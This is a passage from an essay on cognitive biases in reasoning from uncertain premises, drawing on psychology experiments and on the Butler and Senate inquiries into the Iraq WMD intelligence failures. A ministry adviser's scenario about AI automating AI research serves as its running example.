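| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% | 9.2 |

Explaining an Expos victory added 23 percentage points. Explaining a Cardinals or Cubs victory as well removed most or all of that increase, but explaining a Marlins victory did not. The Marlins were in their first season, and new teams nearly always do badly.

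The participants' predicted rankings help explain the difference. The Philadelphia Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. People who had explained only an Expos victory, or an Expos victory and then a Marlins victory, ranked the Phillies third on average. People who had explained victories by the Expos and a plausible rival ranked the Phillies second, ahead of the Expos, even when the rival they had written about was the Cardinals or the Cubs. Finding one plausible alternative seems to have led people to reconsider all the teams. Hirt and Markman suggest that those who struggled to explain a Marlins victory took their difficulty as a sign that the Expos had no serious rivals.

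By the same logic, the adviser would gain little from a second memo on a future they find absurd, such as one in which AI research stops tomorrow. A memo that assumes automating AI research takes another ten years, and explains why, would test S better.

The third study had only about 19 people in each group, so the exact percentages are uncertain. "Unbiased" means only that people gave the same answers as those who had explained nothing. The group that explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance in a division of seven teams, while ranking the Phillies slightly above them. If that group would have given the Phillies at least 46% too, at most 8% was left for the other five teams. A second explanation may therefore remove the effect of the first without making people's estimates accurate.

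### Probabilities inside the assumption

Explaining S may raise the adviser's confidence in S. The other number in the memo, the 80% chance of a government takeover *given* S, may be too high for a different reason. In *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) asked people to estimate conditional probabilities whose true values the researchers already knew. They told 30 students to suppose that someone hears a word and says the first word that comes to mind, then asked what percentage of people would give a particular reply.

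The students estimated on average that 49.6% of people would give the reply, but the true figure was 9.4%. For weakly connected pairs of words, where about 4% of people give the reply, the students guessed about 62%. Every student's average estimate was too high.

Koriat and his co-authors think that naming the outcome changes how people see the condition. For example, someone asked how many people would reply "river" to "bank" immediately thinks of riverbanks, but without the hint might have thought of money. A different reply would draw attention to a different aspect of the word and could seem just as natural. As a result, people don't treat the possible outcomes as fully competing, and their estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes can add up to more than 100%.

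A scenario is more detailed than a single word, so it gives people more to reinterpret. If someone asks the adviser how likely a government takeover is given S, the adviser may picture a version of S in which officials are alarmed and well informed. If someone asks how likely the company is to stay independent, the adviser may picture slow officials and a secretive company. If a fair estimate of the chance of a takeover given S were 40% rather than 80%, the overall probability of a takeover would be (0.10 × 0.40) + (0.90 × 0.05) = 8.5%, down from 12.5%. The adviser would have overestimated the risk even while remembering that S was an assumption.

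In contrast to Hirt and Markman, Koriat and colleagues found that getting people to think about alternative outcomes did little to help. The tasks may be too different to compare directly. Koriat and colleagues' participants had to think of another word, which takes a second, whereas Hirt and Markman's had to build a case for a different winner. Neither set of results supports relying on a quick reminder that other outcomes are possible.

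### Experts and detailed stories

Knowledge of the subject gives some protection against this effect. In the baseball study, people who scored higher on a quiz about the sport were less influenced by explaining an Expos victory, and the football study found something similar. This fits Soter's view that settled beliefs pull people back from what they have only accepted.

But the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that one kind of expert is particularly vulnerable. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on forecasts he collected from political and economic experts over almost 20 years. Collins's summary, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, explains that Tetlock divided the experts into *hedgehogs*, who apply one big idea to everything, and *foxes*, who piece together many smaller and sometimes conflicting ones. Foxes made better forecasts, were more willing to change their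 minds, and were more likely to see the case for outcomes they didn't expect.

In a chapter on the limits of open-mindedness, Tetlock describes asking experts to work through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. Considering each scenario in detail led the experts to raise their probabilities until those for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. The effect was stronger in foxes than in hedgehogs, the experts who relied on one big idea. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss scenarios that clashed with that idea, while foxes could see how each one might happen and gave some probability to all of them.

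For example, suppose an expert gives Canada a 70% chance of staying together and a 30% chance of breaking up. The expert then considers a break-up after a referendum, one after a failed constitutional negotiation and one after an economic crisis. Each seems 20% likely, so the estimated chance of a break-up rises to 60%. Unless the expert lowers the 70%, the probabilities total 130%. Adding them up would expose the error, but an analyst who studies only the break-up scenarios has no estimate for Canada staying together to include in the sum.

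Details can also mislead people when there is only one story. In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability both that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

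That ordering can't be right. Every future that contains both events also contains the suspension, so the probability of both can't exceed the probability of the suspension alone:

P(invasion and suspension) ≤ P(suspension)

The invasion gives a reason for the suspension, which makes the longer story more convincing. Judging the longer story more probable than the suspension alone is an error psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*. Students made the same error with natural disasters, giving a higher probability to a California earthquake that caused a flood and drowned more than 1,000 people than to a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people anywhere in North America.

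Each analyst saw only one version, so no single analyst rated the longer story as more likely than the shorter one it contained. Readers of a scenario are usually in the same position, with no shorter version to compare. Judging a well-told story as a whole can make an estimate too high, although splitting an event into many stages can make it too low.

### How far the results reach

Researchers have found the explanation effect with elections, sport, psychiatric patients and people's predictions about their own performance, so it doesn't depend on one unusual task. Litchfield and Fan note that in 2004 Hirt and other researchers replicated the finding about plausible and implausible alternatives. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1980 that a related remedy, writing down reasons for and against each answer to a quiz question, made people less overconfident, but Sieck and colleagues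 point out that later researchers had difficulty repeating the result. Most of the main experiments date from the 1970s to the 1990s, when psychologists rarely published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance to guard against chance findings, as many do now.

The participants usually had a fixed list of outcomes, which a ministry doesn't. Litchfield and Fan gave people a more open problem, in which a manager complains that staff at a chain of burger restaurants keep stealing food. People who wrote several explanations were more willing to delay acting while they looked for more information. But the researchers also found signs that people with several good explanations felt they needed no more data. A ministry that commissions three scenarios could become more curious about the future or decide that it has covered everything.

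Most participants were students who spent a few minutes on a question that didn't matter to them. AI strategists may spend months on one scenario and discuss it with colleagues working on the same one, which could make the effect much stronger. But strategists also know far more about AI than the students knew about Norwood and Medway, which could make it weaker. Anderson's one-week follow-up is long for these experiments, but planning assumptions last much longer.

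## Experiments on predicting from an uncertain premise

The explanation experiments measured how likely people thought an event was. A planner also has to use that probability to make further predictions, and psychologists have found that people often ignore it when they do. They say a premise is 65% likely and then make the next prediction as if it were certain.

*Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015) illustrates the error with a furry animal seen from a distance. There is a 70% chance it is a rabbit and a 30% chance it is a skunk. If 80% of rabbits hop but only 2% of skunks do, the chance that the animal will hop is about 57%. Someone who settles on "rabbit" and ignores the chance of a skunk will answer 80%.

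### Best guesses in a chain of reasoning

In 1973 the psychologists Gettys, Kelly and Peterson studied *multi-stage inference*, in which the result of one step is the starting point for the next. *Categorical Belief Updating Under Uncertainty* (Dewitt, Li and colleagues, 2021) reviews this work and reports that people often carry forward only their best guess from the first step and ignore its uncertainty.

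The US Army took an interest because intelligence analysts reason in steps. *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis* (Johnson and Halpin, 1974) describes an experiment in which 18 enlisted men had to work out what type of division they were facing. Sometimes they had information about the division itself, and sometimes only about one of its battalions or companies. Each extra step between the information and the division should have made them less sure. They didn't allow enough for this, and their estimates became more extreme relative to the correct ones as the number of steps grew.

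But people don't always discard the uncertainty. Edgar Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, gave 22 enlisted men reports from sources of stated reliability. The men lowered their odds when a source was less reliable, though not by enough when reliability was lowest.

In 1994 Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross found that people make the best-guess error when they use categories. They showed participants coloured shapes drawn by several children. Three of the five triangles were by a child called Bob. When participants saw a new triangle, nearly all said that Bob had probably drawn it, and they put their confidence at about 60%. But they then predicted its colour from Bob's drawings alone, as though no other child could have drawn it.

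Later studies found the same thing with stories. *Influence of Emotionally Charged Information on Category-Based Induction* (Zhu and Murphy, 2013) describes one such story, in which a hospital patient with poor eyesight sees a figure in white and thinks it is the nurse. In one version the figure might instead be an orderly, and in the other a doctor. A doctor is much more likely than an orderly to be able to answer a question about medication, but readers of the two versions usually gave similar answers when asked whether the figure could do so.

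### Stated uncertainty that disappears

Categories might be a special case, since an animal can't be partly a rabbit and partly a skunk. Johnson and his co-authors therefore tested explanations. Their participants read about a lake that had lost its sculpin fish and its crayfish. One species of snail could have caused both losses, or two other species could have caused one each. Participants estimated the chance that the lake also had a bacteria problem. The researchers varied whether each explanation "occasionally" or "usually" led to bacteria.

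In the second experiment, participants first rated how likely each of the two explanations was. The 72 who consistently rated the single species at least as likely as the pair gave the single species 66% on average and the pair 34%. These participants put the chance of bacteria at 60.2% when both explanations only occasionally led to bacteria, and at 70.6% when the single species usually did. When the pair usually did, their estimate was 59.3%, so the pair had no visible effect on their prediction even though they had given it about a one-in-three chance.

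The researchers varied the task in three other experiments. In the first, participants chose an explanation without rating it. In Experiment 3A, the researchers told participants that one snail had a 65% chance of being in the lake and another had a 35% chance. Experiment 3B was the same, except that the researchers added "about 20% of the time" to "occasionally" and "about 80% of the time" to "usually".

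| Which explanation usually leads to bacteria | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3A | Exp. 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50.7% | 60.2% | 66.0% | 34.3% |
| The likelier one | 71.7% | 70.6% | 71.5% | 64.8% |
| The less likely one | 48.5% | 59.3% | 60.7% | 48.0% |

The second experiment is weaker evidence than its averages suggest. Changing the likelier explanation moved predictions by about 10 points, so changing the less likely one, which was about half as probable, should have moved them by only about 5, an effect that is easy to miss. When the researchers compared participants' answers with the shift implied by their own ratings, they found only slight evidence of a shortfall. The evidence was much stronger in experiment 3A.

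Given all four probabilities, participants in 3B took the less likely snail into account. The correct answers were roughly 20%, 59% and 41%. Changing that snail's effect should have raised the prediction by 21 points, from 20% to 41%, and it raised it by about 14. Johnson and his co-authors suggest that people treated the question as a maths problem once they had all the numbers. But the numbers also made the difference between the two words clearer, which may explain some of the improvement. Participants in 3A had put the chance of bacteria at 66% even when both snails caused them only "occasionally", which suggests that they read the word very loosely.

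The same researchers later called this tendency *belief digitization*, because people treat an uncertain claim as certainly true or false, like a bit. *Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020) reports eight studies in which people acknowledged that the less plausible hypothesis might be true but ignored it in their predictions. They did so whether the more plausible hypothesis was simpler, fitted the evidence better or had a stated probability that favoured it. The researchers attribute the error to the difficulty of imagining what would happen in several hypothetical worlds.

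### Forecasting the stock market

People might be more careful when they make financial predictions. In *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, Johnson and Hill (2017) asked people to forecast a stock index three months ahead. In one experiment, participants read that analysts saw a 70% chance that a foreign government would raise public spending and a 30% chance that it would cut it. They also read whether each policy was likely to push US stocks up.

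When neither policy was likely to lift the market, participants predicted a rise of 0.33%. When the more likely policy would lift it, they predicted 3.57%. When only the less likely policy would lift it, they predicted 0.37%, although giving that policy its 30% weight would have produced a forecast of 1.75%.

One objection is that participants may have reported the most likely value of the index (the mode) rather than the average across both policies. The mode depends mainly on the likelier policy, so ignoring the other would be nearly correct. Johnson and Hill reply that everyone would have had to read the question this way to produce such a flat result. Their first experiment is a better answer because it asked for the *probability* that stocks would rise, and a correct estimate depends on both policies. Participants gave the less likely policy about a 17% chance, but making that policy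 good for stocks raised their predictions only from 28.8% to 30.3%, when it should have raised them to 37.6%.

People who said they had more investing experience or knowledge made the error as much as the others. But all the participants were members of the public recruited online, so the result doesn't show that professional investors would make the same error, let alone AI strategists.

### When people keep the less likely case in mind

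Averaging people's answers can obscure differences in how they reasoned. Dewitt and colleagues gave 225 people the track records of two cancer tests, one more accurate than the other, and then described a new patient for whom the tests disagreed. Until someone knows whether the patient has cancer, the disagreement is a reason to trust each test slightly less. Only six people lowered their estimates of both tests' accuracy. A third raised their estimate for the better test and lowered it for the other, as if they knew the better test was right about this patient. Another third changed neither estimate.

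Both large groups were about 75% sure that the better test was right. But the people who had changed nothing said they would need to be 84% sure before raising its estimated accuracy, compared with 76% for those who had acted on their best guess. Dewitt and his co-authors think both groups saw a choice between treating the premise as certain and ignoring it.

Research in economics is also mixed. In a 2025 experiment by Aina and Schneider, participants saw the predictions of two conflicting models, and the most common response was to give full weight to whichever fitted the data better. In the neutral condition of *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), the most common response was instead to weight both models correctly. The paper also describes a 2025 study by Musolff and Zimmermann in which people's stated beliefs still reflected their uncertainty about which model was right, but their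 actions reflected it less as the models became more complex.

People do better when they choose an action from a table of probabilities. Chen, Ross and Murphy (2014), in *Decision making under uncertain categorization*, described a professor choosing a careers book for a student who was 65% likely to be studying science and 35% likely to be studying business. One book was best for scientists, another for business students, and a third was fairly good for both. The third book was the right choice, like the ministry's mixed plan, and people chose the equivalent option 70% of the time. But they also chose it 34% of the time when one subject was 90% to 95% likely and the book for that subject was the better choice. Some may have averaged the numbers in the table without considering how likely each subject was.

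A less likely possibility also gets more attention if it is dangerous. Zhu and Murphy gave 31 students stories such as one about a man with a sore throat. His doctor is fairly sure that he has a minor infection, but mentions a small possibility of either a cold or throat cancer, depending on the version. The students then estimated how likely he was, for example, to have a fever or to need surgery. Across the stories, estimates for outcomes that fitted the dangerous possibility were 10.4 percentage points higher when the story mentioned it. The equivalent increase for the harmless possibility was only 2.9 points, which could easily have been chance.

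The students' predictions shifted about as much as one would expect if they gave the dangerous possibility a 20% chance, rather than treating it as certain. In an earlier check, other people had rated the predicted events about 55 points more likely if the dangerous possibility was definitely true than if the harmless one was. The students' shift of 10.4 points is about a fifth of that.

### How the error could favour an unlikely scenario

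The best-guess error should lead people to ignore a tail scenario. Suppose the science ministry's adviser made this error about S, the scenario in which AI can soon automate AI research, which has a 10% chance of being true. The adviser would then put the chance of a government takeover at 5% instead of 12.5%, as the minister who dismisses S does. Drift produces the opposite mistake, an answer of 80%.

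The explanation effect alone doesn't remove the conflict. Explaining an Expos victory raised the baseball fans' estimate of its probability by 23 points. If writing the memo raised the adviser's estimate of S by as much, from 10% to 33%, the adviser would still think S about twice as likely to be false as true, and would still ignore it.

The result could change if the adviser compares S with several specific dates. Suppose the adviser began with a 10% chance for S and 15% for each of six later periods. If S rises to 33%, the other periods fall to about 11% each. S is then the most likely option, though still probably false, and someone who relies only on the best guess will plan for it. Johnson and his co-authors' experiments had only two possible causes, so they don't show whether people treat the most likely option as certain when its probability is only 33%.

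Another possible explanation, which doesn't require S to seem any more likely, is that people predict from whichever premise they have in mind. In the experiments on lakes and stocks, they had the likelier premise in mind, because nothing in the task favoured the other. A memo that begins with "assume S" makes them think of S instead. If they move on to the next question without dropping the temporary assumption that Koehler described, they will predict from S as though it were certain, while still saying that it has a 10% chance.

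This would fit what the psychologist Jonathan Evans calls the singularity principle, that people think about one hypothetical possibility at a time. Johnson and his co-authors cite related work in which people who read about one cause of an effect ignored other causes when estimating how likely the effect was. But Zhu and Murphy's students took the dangerous possibility into account without abandoning the likelier one, which is evidence against the idea that people simply switch from one to the other. When a second set of stories made the dangerous possibility the likelier one, participants often refused to accept that it was. In the first version of that experiment, they named it as most likely only 34% of the time.

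The two routes would affect the adviser's bets differently. If the adviser has come to think S more likely, they will pay more for a bet on S. If they have only started using S as the premise for other predictions, they will pay the same as before for a bet on S, but too much for a bet on a government takeover.

None of these experiments tested whether working on an unlikely premise makes people predict from it as if it were certain, so the proposed reconciliation is still a conjecture. Researchers could test it by adapting the lake problem. They would tell everyone that the lake has a 90% chance of containing one kind of snail and a 10% chance of containing another kind. Some participants would explain in writing how the unlikely kind got there, some would explain how the likely kind did, and the rest would explain nothing. Everyone would then rate the chance of each kind and predict whether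 the lake has bacteria.

As before, the researchers would vary how often each snail leads to bacteria. If someone takes "occasionally" to mean 20% and "usually" to mean 80%, switching the unlikely snail from one to the other should move their prediction by 6 points, or by 60 if they treat that snail as certain. The conjecture would be right if people who had explained the unlikely snail shifted their predictions by close to 60 points while still giving that snail about a 10% chance. It would be wrong, at least for a task this short, if their predictions still depended only on the likely snail.

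The researchers would have to make sure participants knew they were no longer supposed to assume the unlikely snail was there. They could ask for the prediction on a later page, say that nobody knows which snail the lake contains, and pay for accurate predictions. They could also give the written explanations to new participants, who would be in the position of officials reading the adviser's memo.

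## What inquiries into intelligence failures found

Intelligence agencies may hold a premise for a decade, far longer than the few minutes for which participants held one in these experiments. When an agency turns out to be wrong, governments sometimes let outsiders read the secret files and compare what a source reported, what analysts concluded and what ministers or the public read. The fullest record concerns Iraq. In 2002 the British and American governments believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but nobody found significant stocks after the invasion of March 2003.

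The main British account of the intelligence is the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler Review after Lord Butler, who chaired the Committee of Privy Counsellors that wrote it. Butler's committee read several hundred papers on Iraq by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which agrees a single view among British agencies and departments. The review went back to 1990, partly to see whether estimates from the first Gulf War still affected those of 2002.

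### A worst-case figure loses its assumptions

In November 1990, shortly before that war, a single intelligence report led the JIC to put Iraq's stock of chemical agent at 15,000 to 22,000 tonnes. It soon replaced that figure with a lower one, which analysts calculated from what Iraq's factories could produce:

3,000 to 5,000 tonnes a year × 2 years = 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes

The estimate assumed that the factories had run at full capacity since the end of the Iran-Iraq war and that no earlier stock remained. Iraq later told United Nations inspectors that it had made only 3,859 tonnes of chemical agent in the programme's entire history and had used most of it against Iran, though the inspectors couldn't fully confirm this.

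Butler's committee had no objection to the calculation, because commanders needed to know how much their troops might face and the JIC paper set out its assumptions clearly. The committee thought it would have been highly irresponsible to send forces into battle on the assumption that Iraq had no such weapons. But it criticised JIC papers written after May 1991 for no longer explaining that their figures were worst-case. It warned that estimates of this kind, "shorn of their caveats", could become the "prevailing wisdom".

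The danger was that officials would use the figure to check whether Iraq was telling the truth. Someone who took 10,000 tonnes as a best guess would conclude from a much smaller declaration that Iraq was hiding thousands of tonnes, even if the declaration was honest.

Something similar happened with missiles, even though the analysts had labelled their estimate a worst case. In April 1991 the JIC wrote that Iraq "may have up to 600 left (but probably less)", although it had no direct intelligence on the number. Three weeks later, on the same basis, it was confident that Iraq had substantially under-reported its missiles. By the following January it had cut its estimate to about 100 hidden missiles.

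The evidence is weaker for the chemical figure. The committee described a risk and didn't identify anyone who had made the mistake. The 1991 estimate also changed before 2002. In August 1995 the JIC thought it unlikely that Iraq had a hidden stockpile of any significant size. It grew more suspicious after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected that month and Iraq admitted to a large biological weapons programme that it had previously denied. Analysts were right to take that into account, but the committee saw signs that, between 1995 and 1998, the JIC was again making worst-case estimates and not always saying so.

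### Why the errors leaned one way

Butler's committee found that estimates of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons leaned towards the worst case. Forgotten caveats alone would not explain this, because they should lead analysts to underestimate some dangers and overestimate others. One of the committee's explanations was overreaction to earlier mistakes. In 1990 the JIC had assumed that Iraq was enriching uranium only with centrifuges. Inspectors then discovered that Iraq had explored four methods, and the JIC concluded that, without the war, Iraq could have built a nuclear weapon by 1993, at least two years earlier than it had thought. The JIC had also made overestimates, including the first chemical figure, but Butler's committee found that these had less influence on later work.

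That is a poor way to learn from mixed errors. An agency that has guessed too low on one programme and too high on another has reason to widen its range in both directions, but no obvious reason to move the whole range upwards.

The bias wasn't inevitable. The committee praised the JIC's later work on Iraq's nuclear programme, a subject the JIC had previously misjudged. Those papers recorded where earlier ones had been wrong and considered other explanations of the evidence. The chemical and biological papers did less of this. They also dealt with a harder problem, since a factory that makes pesticides or vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, so the comparison doesn't prove that better habits led to the better assessments.

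The committee's account of plague shows how a precautionary assumption can persist after the reason for it has passed. In November 1990, a new source of unproven reliability reported that Iraq had turned plague into a weapon. Britain vaccinated its troops, and the committee agreed that this was right. But the JIC kept listing plague as a possible or probable Iraqi weapon until 2003, although it received little new intelligence, most of it historical or unconvincing. Officials told the committee that they couldn't exclude plague without new information that ruled out the original report. Such information would have been very hard to get, because it would have had to prove that Iraq had no plague weapon.

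Meanwhile, another suspected weapon, a powdered form of mustard agent, dropped out of JIC papers after February 1993. The evidence for it had been better, since British experts had examined a shell from the Iran-Iraq war that was filled with it. The committee couldn't explain why the JIC had treated the two so differently. An old worst-case assumption can evidently fade or persist for reasons largely unrelated to the evidence.

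### From a tanker truck to a national estimate

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published the American inquiry's findings in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). Most of the report's criticism concerned a National Intelligence Estimate from October 2002. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) explains that such an estimate is supposed to be the most authoritative assessment US intelligence agencies can give.

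The committee's fourth conclusion was about *layering*, which means building a judgment on earlier judgments without carrying their uncertainty forward. The senators accepted that analysts have to reason in steps and that doing so is often useful. They objected when the doubts about each step disappeared from the next. One of their examples runs as follows:

1. A particular tanker truck was present at a site.
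2. Analysts judged that the truck was a possible indicator of activity connected with chemical or biological weapons.
3. Largely on that basis, they judged that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons between sites in the spring of 2002.
4. Largely on *that* basis, they judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical agents and had stockpiled as much as 500 tonnes, much of it in the previous year.

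The estimate included the last judgment and stated flatly that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". It dropped the "possible" from the second step and the "may" from the third. Even if each inference had been fairly likely to hold, the whole chain would have been much less likely to hold, like the adviser's five steps with an 80% chance each. The analysts admitted that they had little specific information about the stockpile, but readers could not tell how much of the case for renewed production depended on the truck.

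A second example was the claim that Iraq's biological weapons programme was active and mostly larger than before 1991. Analysts based it mainly on a belief that Iraq had mobile laboratories. That belief came largely from one informant, code-named Curve Ball, whom American intelligence officers had not been able to question directly.

The Senate committee also found that analysts presumed from the start that Iraq had active programmes, which made it hard for any later report to count against the idea. When informants denied that the weapons existed, analysts assumed they were lying or didn't know. When inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no biological weapons work at a vaccine institute named in the estimate, many analysts blamed the inspectors' inexperience. They took the general shortage of evidence as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding its programmes, though a country with no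 weapons would also have produced very little evidence of them. Koehler described this mistake in people who assume a hypothesis and never ask how well the evidence fits the alternative.

Even the caveats that remained could mislead. The estimate warned that analysts were probably "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts. A reader would conclude that the danger might be greater than stated, but the same lack of information meant that the programmes might have been dormant.

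### A planning scenario becomes a public case

The nearest real equivalent of the science adviser's memo is a pair of JIC papers from 2002. Britain's Ministry of Defence had asked what Saddam Hussein might do if an American-led force attacked. The JIC considered how he might use chemical and biological weapons, which meant assuming that he had them or could quickly make them. In the first paper, dated 21 August, the analysts admitted that they knew little about Iraq's work on such weapons since late 1998. In the second, dated 9 September, they wrote that intelligence "remains limited" and that much of the paper rested on judgement.

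Butler's committee thought a cautious premise was right for military planning. But the public dossier that the government was preparing at almost the same time drew heavily on the September paper. It shortened the paper's judgments, combined separate points and left out the warnings about how limited the intelligence was. The government published the dossier on 24 September, and the prime minister, Tony Blair, told Parliament that day that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

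One sentence in the September paper stated that Iraqi units could have chemical and biological munitions ready to fire in 20 to 45 minutes. The published document contained versions of this claim in four places, including Blair's foreword. The committee concluded that the underlying report was vague. Much of the new human intelligence behind the September paper came from Iraqi officials, most of whom were themselves assuming, without direct knowledge, that Iraq had chemical weapons.

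The committee found no deliberate distortion. In its view, the dossier's judgments went to the outer limits of the intelligence but not beyond them. If that is right, the dossier gave the public the wrong impression even though most of its individual statements were defensible. Experienced readers of JIC papers had seen the warnings in the originals and could allow for them, but people who read only the dossier could not.

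American readers had a similar problem with the US government's estimate. On the day the Senate committee published its findings, the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, admitted that it had been a significant error to issue the short summary at the front without sufficient caveats. In a report by PBS's Kwame Holman, he added that the full text described the doubts and disagreements in much more detail, but that apparently not everyone had read it. The copy that the CIA later released to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, had 93 pages. In a radio interview, published by the CIA as *Acting Director of Central Intelligence John E. McLaughlin Interviewed by Steve Roberts* (2004), McLaughlin said that the argument began after the first five pages. It included three pages of objections to the claim that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium.

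James March and Herbert Simon had described the general process in their 1958 book *Organizations*, where they called it *uncertainty absorption*. People in one part of an organisation draw conclusions from evidence and pass on the conclusions instead of the evidence. The recipients can't easily check the reasoning, so they have to decide how far to trust the sender. If they draw their own conclusions and pass those on, the next reader is one step further from the evidence.

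Organisations can't avoid uncertainty absorption altogether, because a prime minister can't read every agent's report. But a sender can pass on a degree of confidence even when there is no room for the evidence, as in the seven words "possibly, and mainly because of one truck". Uncertainty absorption explains why summaries are a weak point, but they don't have to be as bad as the one McLaughlin regretted. It also doesn't explain the direction of the errors, because doubts about a reassuring conclusion can get lost in the same way.

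### From what was likely to what was possible

Doubts about Iraq's weapons disappeared without anyone announcing a change of method, but in the late 1990s American analysts openly changed the question they were answering about foreign missiles. They had concluded in a 1995 estimate that no country beyond the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states within 15 years. Congress then set up a commission under the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, which reported in July 1998 that North Korea and Iran could each threaten the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, and Iraq within ten. The commission added that Washington might not learn of the decision for several years.

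The commission's conclusion described what a country could achieve *if* it made the decision and pursued it with determination. Six weeks later, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. The rocket failed to put its satellite into orbit, but the third stage surprised American analysts and made the warning look prophetic.

In the next major missile estimate, published in September 1999, analysts gave separate judgments about what countries *could* do and what they were *likely* to do. Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argued that this was one of three changes that accounted for most of the apparent growth in the threat. The other two changes were counting missiles that could reach any part of the 50 states, including the far end of Alaska, and dating the threat from a missile's first test instead of its deployment. Some analysts had also objected,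 and the published summary recorded their view that focusing so much on what countries could develop gave implausible developments too much credence.

A good argument for the new approach was that missile defences take many years to build, so a government that waits until an attack is likely may have waited too long. The estimate also kept its two kinds of judgment apart, which the 2002 estimate did not. But readers can easily overlook the word "could". North Korea first tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in 2017, Iraq never did, and Iran had not done so by 2015, the end of the period the estimate covered. This does not prove that the "could" judgments were false, since a country can be capable of something and not do it. For the same reason, analysts who make such judgments seldom find out that they were wrong.

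By the time of the Iraq estimate, analysts were treating the two questions as one. According to the Senate committee, they presumed that "if Iraq could do something to advance its WMD capabilities, it would". It is impossible to tell from the inquiries whether the 1999 change encouraged this habit, but the committee did list the Rumsfeld Commission among the earlier panels that had warned of weaknesses in American analysis.

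Worst-case thinking also affected earlier estimates of Soviet forces. In June 1961 the CIA and other agencies put the number of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at 50 to 100. By September, with better satellite photographs, they had cut the figure to between 10 and 25, and the true number was lower still. But later in the decade they underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. Critics cited this, and in 1976 the CIA invited a group of outside experts, known as Team B, to reinterpret the intelligence its own analysts had used. Team B found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, but still suggested that it might have deployed one.

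Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA, wrote that a common fallacy in judging another country's intentions is to assume the worst when in doubt. In a 2003 history of the estimates, he concluded that nearly all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong, and that its specific corrections had always made the Soviet threat look greater. An underestimate was followed by a correction that went too far, much as Butler's committee found in Britain. The Team B case also shows that bringing in outsiders to challenge an estimate doesn't guarantee a more moderate one.

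### Critics and defenders of the Iraq inquiries

Some critics thought the inquiries were too lenient on politicians. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that members of the Bush administration had exaggerated the threat far more than the flawed intelligence did. It said they had dropped the caveats and probabilities from their public statements and treated it as certain that Saddam Hussein would give weapons to terrorists, when the CIA had correctly concluded otherwise. The Senate committee had postponed the question of public statements to a second phase. In 2008 it reported that much of what officials had said about Iraq's weapons reflected the estimates but left out the disagreements, and that the claim about terrorists contradicted the available intelligence.

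The criticism affects what we can conclude from the Iraq case. Clearer labelling might help if an official forgets a condition when summarising a long paper, but it will help much less if a politician leaves the condition out to win an argument. The record doesn't always show which happened, and both could have happened to the same sentence.

In the CIA interview, McLaughlin also complained that the senators had judged the agencies on one subject at one time and ignored successes such as exposing Libya's weapons programmes and the nuclear smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. To get Iraq right, he said, analysts would have had to overturn a belief held by the entire world. He added that consulting outside experts might have made the estimate even more confident, because most of them were surer than the CIA that the weapons existed. Butler's committee reported that even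 Hans Blix, who led the UN inspections in 2002 and 2003, had a private gut feeling that Iraq still had prohibited items.

These are fair reasons to have suspected Iraq, and the Senate committee accepted that analysts could reasonably conclude that Iraq *may* have kept weapons, but it objected to the statement that Iraq *has* them. The belief of other governments was also weaker support than it looked, to the extent that they relied on the same UN reports and the same Iraqi record of deception.

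Both countries changed their procedures. The Toledo Blade (2004) reported that the CIA had added devil's advocate reviews to all future national estimates. In Britain, according to evidence in the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, the front page of every JIC assessment came to include a box on the strengths and weaknesses of its intelligence. That puts the warning next to the key judgments, where a hurried reader will see it. The Iraq Inquiry also agreed with Butler's committee that combining the JIC's assessment and the government's argument for action in one document had been a mistake.

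This agreement is some evidence that the findings are right, but the inquiries were not independent of one another. The Iraq Inquiry listed four earlier British investigations into aspects of the same intelligence. Butler's committee had used evidence gathered by two of them, and all of them examined the same events.

### Ignored warnings and ordinary forecasts

All these investigators knew how events had turned out, an advantage Butler's committee acknowledged. A caveat that looks vital in hindsight may have been one of hundreds at the time.

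Inquiries are also a biased sample. Suppose analysts adopt a worst-case assumption 200 times and in ten cases forget that it is an assumption. If five of those ten lead to disasters and then to inquiries, the published record will contain only cases where analysts forgot, although they remembered in 95% of all cases. Butler's committee reduced this problem a little by also studying Libya and the Khan network, where it found that the intelligence had been good. But nobody has counted how often analysts make worst-case assumptions and handle them properly.

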